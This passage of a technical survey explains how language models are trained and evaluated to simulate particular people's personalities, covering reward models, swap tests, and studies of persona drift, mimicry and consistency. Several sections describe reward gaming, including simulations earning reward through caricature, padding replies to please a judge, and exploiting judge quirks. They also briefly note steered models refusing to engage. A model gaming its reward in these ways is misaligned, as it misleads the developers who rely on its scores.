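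Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

Suppose raters compare a warm and a blunt reply to the friend with the job offer, and 70% prefer the warm one. The best fit makes the predicted probability 0.7 as well, which gives a reward gap of

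$$r_{\text{warm}} - r_{\text{blunt}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

The chatbot's training then looks for a policy $\pi$, a set of probabilities for possible replies, that earns a high reward without straying too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

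The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ grows as the two models' probabilities move apart, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The best possible policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{warm})}{\pi^*(\text{blunt})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{warm})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{blunt})} \times e^{0.85/\beta}.$$

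With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting odds, the best policy would give the warm reply 70% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would give the warm reply about 4,800 times as often as the blunt one. A prompt telling the model to play a blunt person changes the starting odds, but even if it makes the blunt reply 100 times as likely as the warm one, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ still gives the warm reply about 48 times as often.

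Real training stops well short of this optimum. The calculation also assumes that the reward gap stays at 0.85 when the prompt describes a blunt person. A reward model receives the whole prompt, so it could learn that bluntness suits some people. But it could learn this only from raters who judged replies with a persona in mind, and most raters judge them as replies from an ordinary assistant.

Many recent role-play methods use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same message, and the program compares each reply's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

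$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes replies with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRPO* that this is a weakness for role-play, because the best reply in a group gets a positive $A_i$ even if all the replies are out of character. For example, three generic replies with rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would get −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so training would reinforce the third even if it sounds nothing like Ruth.

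### A swap test for rewards

A developer can check whether a reward is personality-sensitive by keeping the reply the same and changing the target person. A change in the score isn't enough, however, because training uses only differences between replies. Suppose that with Ruth as the target, a reward gives her real reply 0.8 and Marek's 0.5, and that with Marek as the target it gives them 0.6 and 0.3. Both scores changed, but Ruth's reply leads by 0.3 each time, so training would push both simulations towards her. A stricter test measures how much the lead changes. With $y_R$ and $y_M$ for the two people's real replies to the same message,

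$$S = \big[r(y_R \mid \text{Ruth}) - r(y_M \mid \text{Ruth})\big] - \big[r(y_R \mid \text{Marek}) - r(y_M \mid \text{Marek})\big].$$

Here $S$ is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the reward fails. A useful reward would give a clearly positive $S$ for most pairs of people, including those who are fairly alike.

### Scoring how human a reply sounds

*HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) built a reward for sounding human. The researchers began with 557 rounds of a Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a language model and must say which is which. GPT-5 compared the conversations and listed reasons for its guesses, which the researchers condensed into 32 statements and then cut to 16. A judge model rates a conversation from 1 to 5 on each statement, and the reward is a weighted sum of the ratings. The researchers fitted the weights to separate people from language models, and the resulting reward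 classified 77% of the conversations correctly.

Brief, casual replies have the largest weight (1.37). Small typos and uneven punctuation (0.71) and lower-case texting (0.47) also have positive weights, while natural follow-up questions have a negative one (−0.43). The weights reflect how people texted in one experiment, and Hasan and colleagues warn that they are not a universal measure of human-likeness.

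The formula doesn't refer to a target person, so $S$ is always zero. Worse, the reward is higher for some real people than for others. Suppose the judge rates Ruth 2 for brevity, 1 for typos, 1 for lower case and 5 for follow-up questions, and Marek 5, 4, 5 and 1. Marek then scores 9.8 points more than Ruth on these four statements, so training a simulation of Ruth with this reward would make it write more like Marek. For comparison, the average gap between people and a chatbot was only 3.0 points in a separate set of medical conversations.

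The reward does achieve its aim. Hasan and colleagues used it to train models to play invented patients. Then 69 participants, acting as doctors, compared pairs of chatbots. The trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a win rate of 62%, compared with 54% for the untrained version. But after training, its ratings on several statements, including those about brevity and follow-up questions, varied less between conversations. The researchers don't consider this conclusive, but it suggests that the simulated patients had become more alike.

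### Testing reward models on role-play

A developer can try to make a general reward model take account of a persona by including the persona in its input. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*. Each case in their benchmark has a character profile, a conversation and two candidate replies. A reward model is right if it gives the higher score to the reply that human annotators preferred, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The table shows the average over all seven categories and the result for role consistency, the category closest to personality.

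| Model | Average (%) | Role consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B reward model | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| Tulu 3 70B reward model | 70.4 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.6 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| QRM Llama 3.1 8B reward model | 47.4 | 40.9 |
| OffsetBias Llama 3 8B reward model | 47.2 | 39.4 |
| RoleRM | 88.3 | 80.3 |

The best general reward model averaged about 70%, and two did worse than guessing. The role consistency percentages imply only 71 cases, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 are also well behind current models, which may judge role-play better.

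RoleRM is the researchers' own reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Annotators read a profile and a conversation, then ranked five candidate replies. The researchers turned the rankings into pairs, added other preference data, and trained RoleRM with the Bradley-Terry method. They report that it scored over 24% higher than the best open model, a difference of 17.7 percentage points. RoleRM may have had an advantage because some of its training data came from the same collections as the benchmark and its annotators used similar criteria. Even so, role consistency was its weakest category.

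The benchmark also can't show how much a reward depends on the profile, because both replies in a case are for the same character. The annotators also considered general qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, so a reward model could often pick the right reply just because it was better written. The swap test would require scoring the same two replies again with another character's profile.

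### Inferring traits from text

Another option is to estimate the traits that a reply expresses and compare them with the target person's. With $\hat{t}_i(y)$ for the estimated score on trait $i$ and $t_i$ for the person's own score, the reward could be

$$r(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} \big|\hat{t}_i(y) - t_i\big|.$$

This would pass the swap test for Ruth and Marek, whose traits differ, but fail for Ruth and anyone with the same five scores.

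It also requires a program that can infer traits from text. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats this task as one of the three main problems in research on language models and personality. The results described earlier suggest that such inferences are only roughly accurate, even with a lot of text. Scores that GPT-4o inferred from a half-hour interview correlated with people's own scores at only about 0.5. The BIG5-CHAT classifier was right 80% of the time, but it only had to distinguish high from low trait levels in posts that a model had written to express a single trait.

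A reward usually has to score one reply at a time. Marek's 14-word answer to his friend suggests that he is impulsive, but gives little evidence about his openness or neuroticism. A developer could get a steadier estimate by scoring fifty replies together, but then the reward wouldn't show which ones to reinforce.

### Rewards that a program can check

If the record contains the person's real reply, a developer can compare the simulation's reply with it instead of estimating traits. The simplest comparison counts shared words. BLEU-1, a machine-translation measure, is the share of the simulated reply's words that also appear in the real one, with a penalty if the simulated reply is too short. Replacing Ruth's real reply with Marek's changes the score, so word overlap passes the swap test.

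A reward based on word overlap can favor the wrong advice. Suppose Ruth wrote: "I wouldn't sign anything before finding out what a flat costs there." The reply "I would sign before finding out what a flat costs there" shares 10 of its 11 words with hers but recommends the opposite. "Check the rents first, and commit to nothing until then" gives the same advice as Ruth but shares no words with her sentence.

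*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses word overlap as one of three rewards that a program can check. Before it replies, the model has to identify which of ten aspects of the character, such as memory, worldview or emotion, matters most at that moment and give the relevant detail. If a friend asks Ruth for a loan, the right aspect might be memory, and the relevant detail might be that she is saving for medical treatment. One reward checks whether the aspect exactly matches a reference label, and another uses BLEU-1 to compare the detail with a reference description. The third measures word overlap between the reply and a reference reply.

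Training with these rewards on only 650 examples raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on the benchmark CharacterBench from 3.73 to 3.83 out of 5. The gains were largest in remembering the conversation (3.94 to 4.44) and in factual accuracy (2.36 to 2.69), while human-likeness fell slightly. Factual accuracy was 2.42 without the rewards for aspect and detail, and 2.30 without the overlap reward. Checkable rewards therefore seem best at making a model use the right facts about a character. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based matching handles subtler psychological reasoning poorly. The labels are another obstacle to simulating private individuals. Someone like Ruth would have to explain what she had in mind when she wrote each reply, and labelled data about her are already scarce.

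### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can recognize that "check the rents first" and "find out what a flat costs" are the same advice. *MOA* (2025), by Liao, Wang and colleagues, uses GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o receives the persona, the message and the reply, and follows written criteria to give separate scores for basic conversation, knowledge of the persona and style. Because the persona is part of the input, changing the target person can change the knowledge and style scores, though how reliably it does so depends on the judge.

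A reply's score for basic conversation should be the same whoever the target is, but it can outweigh the other two scores when all three are averaged. Suppose the target is Marek. A fluent, generic reply gets 1.0 for conversation and 0.5 on each of the other scores, while a reply that sounds just like him gets 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The generic reply has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.63.

### Rewarding the states behind a reply

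In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) combine a language-model judge with the person's real reply. They argue that copying real replies is the wrong goal because people word the same opinion differently at different times. Someone who disagrees with a plan might write "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next. A model trained to copy that person's replies may learn their emojis but miss their opinion. When the researchers fine-tuned models on users' replies, the models imitated the users' tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion.

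HumanLM learns to predict six kinds of state behind a person's reply: their beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance on the topic, and way of communicating, such as whether they ask questions or give evidence.

1. The model receives a profile of a user and something to respond to, such as a news story.
2. For one kind of state, chosen at random, it writes several descriptions of what this user's state might be. For Ruth's emotion, it might write "worried that her friend will commit too early".
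3. A judge, GPT-5-mini, compares the descriptions side by side and scores each from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the user's real reply. When it scored them separately, it could give a vague description full marks.
4. At other times the model writes a whole reply, after reasoning about the user's states, and the judge scores that too.
5. GRPO reinforces whatever scored above the group's average.

To score a simulated reply, the judge picks one to three key points from the real reply, rates how well the simulation matches each, and averages the ratings. It then applies a penalty for unsupported additions. If the key points in Ruth's real reply were the notice period and the cost of flats, a simulated reply that covered only the cost would get at most 0.5.

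Scoring each state separately addresses a problem with scoring only whole replies. Suppose Ruth's real reply expresses worry about money, support for the move and dry humour. If three simulated replies each get a different one of these right, a judge that scores whole replies would give them similar scores, and training would reinforce all three about equally, including their mistakes.

The researchers collected about 216,000 replies from 26,000 users and started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For most of the data, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each user's profile from up to 20 of their earliest replies, and the test used later posts. Claude also scored the test, so that the model couldn't do well just by exploiting quirks of the judge used in training. The table compares HumanLM with the best alternative for each type of data, on a scale from 0 to 100.

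| Type of reply | Users | Replies | Best alternative | HumanLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments on news | 10,900 | 43,273 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Amazon book reviews | 209 | 40,136 | 13.6 | 18.5 |
| Reddit comments on personal conflicts | 4,567 | 45,716 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Responses to political blog posts | 5,303 | 50,273 | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| Messages to chatbots | 4,801 | 29,334 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 399 | 7,577 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

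HumanLM scored highest on all six, by an average of 16.3% in relative terms. It averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with 10.4 for a model that also reasoned before replying but learned only from scores for whole replies. That difference is good evidence for rewarding states separately. A model fine-tuned on the real replies scored 6.5, below the untrained model's 9.5. By this measure, even HumanLM missed most of what people said.

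The researchers also had 111 people write a response to a Reddit post and then rate three simulated versions for similarity to their own. Participants rated HumanLM's version the most similar 41% of the time, compared with 31% for the untrained model with reasoning and 28% for the model trained on whole replies. HumanLM's average rating was 6.5 out of 10. The paper gives two different figures for the share who found its version at least mostly similar, 55.9% and 68.6%.

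HumanLM's reward passes the swap test whenever two people's real replies make different points. It's less clear how much the trained model depends on the profile. A model that had only learned what Reddit users tend to say about family quarrels would also score better. Some of the gain must come from general patterns like these, because HumanLM improved slightly on the chatbot messages, which came without profiles. The researchers could measure how much the model depends on profiles by giving it other users' profiles and checking how far its scores fall, but their main results don't include this test.

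The reward is also designed to ignore surface wording. Training with it could teach a simulation of Marek to encourage his friend, but not to write in lower case. A developer who wanted both would need to add a reward for style, such as the one in *PersRM-R1*.

### How training can reward a caricature

An exaggerated reply can earn more reward than a lifelike one. Suppose a developer trains a simulation of Ruth using a classifier's probability that the writer is introverted as the reward. Her real reply might get 0.70, and a reply that adds how much she dreads meeting new people might get 0.99. With $\beta = 0.1$, if both replies were equally likely before training, the best policy makes the exaggerated one $e^{2.9}$, or about 18, times as likely as the real one. Rewarding closeness to Ruth's actual score would remove this incentive, but only if the classifier can tell moderate introversion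 from extreme introversion.

Language-model judges can create a similar incentive. Liao and colleagues warn that longer replies with more facts may score higher for knowledge of the persona, even when the facts are redundant. A simulation of Ruth could then raise its score by mentioning in every conversation that she lost money on a flat. Rewarding consistency from one turn to the next wouldn't prevent this, because a caricature can be consistent.

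There is little direct evidence of exaggeration. The clearest case comes from BIG5-CHAT, where performance in mathematics collapsed after DPO training for high neuroticism but not after ordinary fine-tuning. DPO may be prone to exaggeration because it rewards the model for widening the gap between the neurotic reply and the calm one, without defining how much neuroticism is enough.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that training makes characters generic. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, they trained three small models with GRPO and tested them on the role-play benchmark CoSER. Rewards from a language-model judge rose while the models kept writing stock gestures and thoughts that would fit almost any character.

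| Model | Overall score, before and after | Character fidelity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3 → 45.8 | 37.4 → 34.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.1 → 45.4 | 35.7 → 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7 → 43.3 | 30.2 → 35.1 |

The overall score rose for all three, but both Qwen models became less faithful to their characters. The reward may not be the only cause, since the trained models also had a reasoning step that the originals lacked. Tang and colleagues report in *CRPO* that GRPO improved Qwen3-8B's average on CharacterBench, but of the two scores for keeping to a character's attributes, one fell from 4.56 to 4.19 and the other rose from 4.19 to 4.41.

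Both teams try to correct this by comparing the model with and without the character profile. Xu and colleagues measure how much the profile changes the model's uncertainty about each token. When a reply scores well, they give more weight in training to the tokens where that change is large. This brought character fidelity to 37.5 for Qwen2.5 and 39.3 for Qwen3, but for Llama it was slightly lower than with plain GRPO. Tang and colleagues add one reply written without the profile to each group as a bad example. If three in-character replies all have a style reward of 0.5, plain GRPO gives each a value of zero and the model learns nothing. Adding a generic reply with a reward of 0.1 raises the value of the other three to about 0.6.

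These comparisons resemble a swap test in which the second person is generic. They can teach a model not to sound like a default assistant, but they can't teach it to tell Ruth from Marek. Both also favour whatever sets a character apart, which could encourage caricature, since Ruth often writes "happy birthday" just like everyone else.

### Pleasing a person or resembling them

A reward can pass the swap test and still measure the wrong thing. Singh and colleagues' method, FSPO, learns rewards for individual users. The model predicts a user's next choice between two replies from a few of their past choices. If someone asked what to do at the weekend and preferred taking the children to a museum over a bar crawl, the model should rank a family resort higher when they ask about Mexico. For someone who preferred the bar crawl, the ranking would reverse.

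Researchers trained a personalized model on over a million choices by invented users. Other invented users preferred its replies to those of a model without personalization 87% of the time, and real people who asked open-ended questions did so 70% of the time. These are good results for an assistant, but they measure which replies people like to receive rather than which ones they would write.

A developer could use the same method to reward resemblance by asking Ruth "Which of these would you have sent?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" Each choice between two replies provides at most one bit of information, so ten choices could distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of person. The developer could get many more choices from her archive, with no extra work from her, by pairing each of her real replies with an alternative. If a chatbot wrote all the alternatives, the reward model could learn to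 recognize human writing in general instead of Ruth's, and would then score Marek's replies just as highly. Other people's replies to similar messages would be better alternatives, but the developer would need those people's private messages too.

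## Keeping a personality through a conversation

A questionnaire gives everyone the same items, and Ruth's answer to one hardly affects her answer to the next. In a conversation, her reply depends on who is writing to her, the setting, and everything they have already written to each other. If her friend responds to the question about the notice period with "you sound like my mother", Ruth's next message depends on how she takes teasing from this particular friend. *CAPE*, by Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, calls the usual practice of asking models isolated questions the "Disney World test" because it leaves out the history that shapes real replies.

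Errors also carry over from one turn to the next, because the model's input includes its own earlier replies. If the simulation of Ruth has sent three gushing messages, the conversation now contains evidence that Ruth gushes, and the fourth will probably gush too.

### One person in many situations

A simulation that never varied would also be wrong, because real people do. In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An introvert can be lively at one moment and silent at the next, and what stays stable is the average around which the behaviour varies. Latent state-trait theory, a related approach, describes person $u$'s behaviour in context $c$ as

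$$\psi_{u,c} = \tau_u + \sigma_{u,c} + \epsilon_{u,c},$$

where $\tau_u$ is the stable trait, $\sigma_{u,c}$ is the effect of the situation on this person, and $\epsilon_{u,c}$ is measurement error.

Suppose a reader rates the extraversion of Ruth's messages from 1 to 5, and the average is 3.5 for messages to her sister, 2.0 for those to friends and 1.5 for those to colleagues. A simulation that writes to everybody at 2.3, the average of the three, is too uniform, and her sister would find it oddly stiff. A simulation that starts a chat with her sister at 3.5 and sinks to 2.0 by the twentieth message may have drifted. But Ruth may get tired of long chats herself, so we need to check her record to tell whether the change is an error.

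Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much people vary. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, and had GPT-4o fill in questionnaires as the person who wrote each post. Differences between people accounted for only 26–28% of the variance in the resulting 26 scores. The other 72–74% was variation between posts by the same person.

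The larger share includes measurement error, which was probably considerable. The researchers processed each post in two ways, and the two versions of the same score had an average correlation of just 0.06. Small samples create another problem. Even if the scores were pure noise, people's averages over three posts would still differ, with a third of the variance of a single score. Without a correction, the share between people would then seem to be

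$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = 25\%.$$

The researchers acknowledge that sampling error inflates their estimate, and with one method the estimate ranged only from 25% to 27% across all 26 scores. Their split therefore doesn't measure how stable people are. Their comparison of forums is better evidence that context matters. Posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general forum, and posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement, although some of these differences may reflect the topic more than the writer's state.

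Harry and colleagues also found that language models respond weakly to such differences. Three models answered 127 questions, each time with one of six descriptions of the user's psychological state, such as distressed or driven. Adding a description changed the replies, but the choice of description made little difference. The models were answering these users rather than simulating them, so this is only indirect evidence that a simulation would be too uniform.

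### Unstable answers and fading personas

Models can be inconsistent even on a questionnaire. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave 25 open models the Big Five Inventory and a test of dark traits, with the questions in 250 random orders. They turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so any variation came from the order. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters gave answers with a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. An item that gets a 4 in nine orders out of ten and a 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3.

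That variation is small, and people also change some of their answers when they retake a test. More surprisingly, two apparent remedies often failed. Having models reason before they answered made their answers more variable in most cases. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the input made answers steadier in models with more than 50 billion parameters, but much less steady in smaller ones. Sandhan and colleagues, by contrast, found that history made answers more consistent in the seven models they tested. Tosato's history contained only other items from the questionnaire, so neither result shows how an hour of chat would affect a simulation of Ruth.

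A persona may lose influence on the replies as a conversation gets longer. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and others that models drift significantly from their personas within about eight turns because of "attention decay". When a model produces a word, it draws on all the earlier words with weights that add up to 1. If the persona takes up 200 words and the conversation 100, equal weights would give the persona two-thirds of the total. After 1,800 words of conversation, its share would be a tenth. Real weights are far from equal, but the persona still makes up less and less of the text the model draws on.

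A questionnaire may not detect that a persona is fading. In *Stable Personas* (2026), simulated people's answers about themselves barely changed between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation. For those with the strongest version of the persona, the average self-report rose by 0.20 points, while observers' ratings of how strongly they expressed the persona fell by between 2.7 and 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format. The two scales may not be comparable, but only the observers' ratings fell. The model can probably still find the right answers in its prompt when asked about its personality, even after its ordinary replies have stopped reflecting it.

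### When should a persona change?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, tackle a related kind of drift, in an assistant's record of its user's preferences. Their system, CORE, holds a probability for each possible value of a preference. At every turn it estimates what the latest message suggests, then chooses whether to commit the evidence to the record, defer it until it is clearer, or ignore it. If it commits, the new probability of value $v$ is

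$$b_t(v) \propto b_{t-1}(v)\, e^{g_t \Delta_t(v)},$$

where $\Delta_t(v)$ is the strength of the evidence for $v$ and $g_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much it counts. Deferring or ignoring sets $g_t$ to 0.

Suppose a simulation of Ruth has such a record, which gives a 90% probability that she is cautious about money and a 10% probability that she is bold. A friend teases her about her caution three times, and each time the evidence favours "bold" by 1 in log-odds. If the system always committed with $g_t = 1$, the odds of "cautious" would fall from 9 to $9e^{-3} \approx 0.45$, a probability of 31%, even though Ruth had not changed.

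Zhang and colleagues tested CORE on a benchmark called PERSIST (unrelated to Tosato's test suite of the same name). Each conversation first establishes a user's preferences, then introduces vague or passing hints, and finally applies pressure, such as an appeal to authority or a claim of urgency. CORE's drift score, which measures the probability placed on wrong values, was 10.1, compared with 12.6 for the best alternative on the same small Llama model. Without the choice between committing, deferring and ignoring, CORE's drift rose to 15.4. CORE still accepted clear statements that a preference had changed.

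An assistant should resist this kind of pressure because its user's preferences haven't changed, but a simulation should resist only if the person it simulates would. If the real Ruth always gives in when her sister presses her, a simulation that holds firm is less accurate, even though it is more stable than she is.

### Taking on the partner's personality

People unconsciously copy the manner of whoever they are talking to, which psychologists call the chameleon effect. *Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025) tested whether chatbots do the same. GPT-4o mini played a user with one of 100 strong personalities, such as "chronically cynical", in one of 50 scenarios, such as asking for a refund. The chatbot being tested played a helper with no assigned personality. Both wrote ten messages and filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire before and after the conversation. The researchers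 ran 1,000 conversations with each of seven chatbots.

The chatbots' personalities shifted towards those of their users. The correlation between a user's score on a trait and the change in the chatbot's score on that trait averaged 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.34 for conscientiousness, 0.31 for extraversion and 0.27 for imagination, and was weakest for emotional stability. A correlation of 0.38 means that the user's agreeableness accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the chatbot's agreeableness changed.

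In a separate run of 500 conversations, the researchers told GPT-4o mini not to change its personality or imitate the user, but this instruction did not significantly reduce the effect. In 100 longer conversations, they measured Mistral Small 3's traits after each of its 30 replies. Most of the change came in the first few exchanges. Extraversion and emotional stability settled within five turns, while conscientiousness kept changing for up to ten. A simulation could therefore take on its partner's manner well before the conversation is long enough for its persona to fade.

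The simulated users had exaggerated personalities, so the researchers also studied 600 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o mini read each conversation and filled in the questionnaire as if it had written ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT's estimated extraversion again correlated with the user's, at 0.38. But GPT-4o mini had also estimated the users' traits from the same transcripts, so part of the correlation may come from using the same model to rate both sides of a conversation.

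These chatbots had no assigned persona, so a simulation of Ruth might keep its personality better than they did. The simulated users did have personas, and the changes in their scores showed no significant correlation with the chatbots' initial scores. This is only weak evidence that a persona helps, because without assigned personalities the chatbots probably all started with similar scores, leaving few differences for the users to copy.

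Eliminating the effect would also be a mistake. Ruth may well write more casually to Marek than to her boss, and a simulation of her should shift by the same amount. Xing and colleagues compared chatbots with one another, not with people in the same conversations, so their correlations don't show whether the chatbots adapted too much.

### Human and simulated pairs in a dispute

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, compared models with people in the same setting. They used 248 recorded role-plays in which a buyer and a seller argued by text over a sports jersey the buyer had bought online for a sick nephew. The two had to settle whether there would be a refund, whether each would withdraw their negative review, and who would apologize. All the participants had taken a Big Five test.

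The researchers then had pairs of models act out the same dispute. GPT-4o mini generated 500 conversations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash generated 250 each. The researchers drew the simulated personalities from the distribution of scores among the human participants, so the profiles matched the group rather than particular people. They described each profile with 15 adjectives, three per trait, and used "very" or "a bit" to mark the strength.

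They measured nine things about each participant. Three were outcomes: the value of the deal to that person, whether they accepted an offer, and whether they stayed instead of walking away. The other six described tactics. GPT-4o labelled each statement as competitive (threats and appeals to rules or fairness), cooperative (such as proposals and concessions) or neither, with 81% accuracy on a test set. One measure was escalation:

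$$\text{escalation} = \frac{\text{competitive replies to non-competitive turns}}{\text{partner's non-competitive turns}}.$$

If Marek makes eight friendly or neutral moves and Ruth answers two of them with a threat, her escalation is 25%. The researchers used regression to estimate how each measure depended on a participant's own five traits, the partner's five traits, and who was the buyer. They found seven statistically significant links between traits and behaviour in the human pairs.

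| Link in the human pairs | GPT-4o mini | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| More neurotic people accept offers less often | no | no | no |
| People accept more often from a more neurotic partner | no | no | no |
| More extraverted people compete more | yes | no | yes |
| People compete more with a more extraverted partner | yes | no | yes |
| People compete less with a more conscientious partner | no | no | no |
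| More open people return cooperation more often | no | no | no |
| People return cooperation less often to a more conscientious partner | no | no | no |

The models also showed links that the human data lacked (16 for GPT-4o mini, 9 for Gemini and 7 for Claude). In all three models, more agreeable negotiators got worse deals, but among people no trait significantly affected the value of the deal. GPT-4o mini and Claude also escalated less when their profile was agreeable, which people did not. The models apparently treat "agreeable" as an instruction to give way, even though an agreeable person can still insist on a refund.

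The missed links are weaker evidence than the added ones. The researchers ran about 90 tests on each group, covering ten traits for each of nine measures. At the usual 5% threshold, 4 or 5 would be significant by chance even if traits had no effect, so some of the seven human links may not be real. The evidence linking agreeableness to worse deals is much stronger, with a probability below 0.1% of the link arising by chance in each model. Part of the link could still come from the set-up, because the researchers made agreeable models give more weight to the apology, as agreeable people do.

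GPT-4o mini differed from people more in the effect of being a buyer or seller than in the effect of any trait. Human sellers got deals worth about 6 points less to them than the deals were to buyers, while GPT-4o mini's sellers came out about 34 points ahead. An accurate description of Ruth's traits won't correct a simulation that misjudges how anyone would behave as a seller.

The models also varied their tactics less than people did during a conversation. People began mostly with facts, then moved to their needs, proposals and concessions. The models tended to open with proposals, conceded earlier, and kept a similar mix of tactics throughout, though Claude partly followed the human pattern. An average over the whole conversation would hide this failure to vary. All three models are now old, and fifteen adjectives give only a limited description of a personality, so a newer model given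 Ruth's own messages might do better.

### Rewarding consistency

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, train the model not to drift from its assigned personality. One problem that motivated this work was that simulated patients would begin a therapy session depressed and become cheerful after a turn or two. The researchers connect this to the upbeat manner that assistant training rewards.

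They define three measures, each scored by a judge model that answers 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. Prompt-to-line consistency compares every reply $r_t$ with the persona $P$:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t).$$

If eight out of ten replies fit the persona, the score is 0.8. Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with all the earlier ones and takes the lowest result, so a single contradiction is enough to fail a reply:

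$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

The third measure uses questions about the persona, such as whether a patient likes crowds. At each turn, it checks whether the answers implied by the conversation match the persona.

A model can score high on one measure of consistency and much lower on another. Before training, a small Gemma model playing a student scored 0.93 for consistency with its own earlier lines but only 0.51 for consistency with its persona, because it steadily played a different student from the one it was assigned.

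The training works as follows.

1. One model receives a persona and plays a patient, a student or a chat partner. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, plays the therapist, teacher or other partner.
2. They hold a whole conversation, and the judge gives each of the first model's replies a reward for fitting the persona.
3. PPO then updates the first model's weights, treating a whole reply as one action and the conversation so far as the situation in which the model chose it.
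4. The updated model holds new conversations, and the cycle repeats.

Training raised the prompt-to-line consistency of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% in lessons and 37.6% in therapy. If the model started from the same scores as in the team's earlier tests (0.62, 0.82 and 0.66), it reached about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. The scores stayed high in longer conversations of up to 60 turns. The researchers used the same measure for training and testing, which favours their method, although they report that human raters also noticed an improvement.

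Rewarding a model for fitting a fixed persona can penalize justified change, as the researchers acknowledge. A patient who feels slightly better after good advice may lose points, and so may a simulation of Ruth that drops its objections once her friend explains that the employer will pay for a flat. The reward may also favour bland replies. "That makes sense" is consistent with almost any persona, so it would receive the full reward for both Ruth and Marek and fail the swap test.

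### Steering that changes with the situation

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, vary activation steering with the topic instead of applying the same shift for every topic. They first looked at which neurons, the units inside a model's layers, become active when the model plays a personality. The pattern for a single trait differed as much between topics as the patterns for different traits did. Their method, IRIS, uses these differences in three steps.

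1. **Identify.** For each of 30 topics, the model answers questions once with a prompt to show a trait and once with a prompt to show its opposite. The program records how often each neuron is active in the two cases and keeps those that differ by more than 10 percentage points.
2. **Retrieve.** Given a new question, the program again compares the model's activity under the two prompts, then measures how closely the difference resembles each topic's stored pattern. It turns the similarities into weights $e_t$ that add up to 1.
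3. **Steer.** It raises the neurons that support the trait, in proportion to those weights, and switches off the opposing neurons for the topics that match best.

A supporting neuron with original activation $n$ gets the new value

$$n' = n + \sum_{t} e_t\, \gamma\, a_{95}\, f(\Delta P_t),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the overall strength, $a_{95}$ is a high but normal activation for that neuron, and $f(\Delta P_t)$ is larger for neurons that distinguish the trait from its opposite more clearly on topic $t$. Suppose a question is 70% like the topic of work and 30% like family. With $\gamma = 1$, $a_{95} = 2$, and $f$ at 0.5 for work and 0.2 for family, the neuron rises by 2 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.82.

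GPT-4o rated how strongly replies expressed the intended trait on the researchers' own benchmark of varied situations. IRIS averaged 9.26 out of 10, compared with 9.09 for a method that steers the same way on every topic, 9.10 for the best prompt and 9.27 for LoRA fine-tuning. Five human evaluators ranked IRIS's replies first 35% of the time, compared with 29% for the best prompt. The gains over prompting are modest, and strong steering sometimes made the model refuse to engage, for instance when it was meant to be low in openness.

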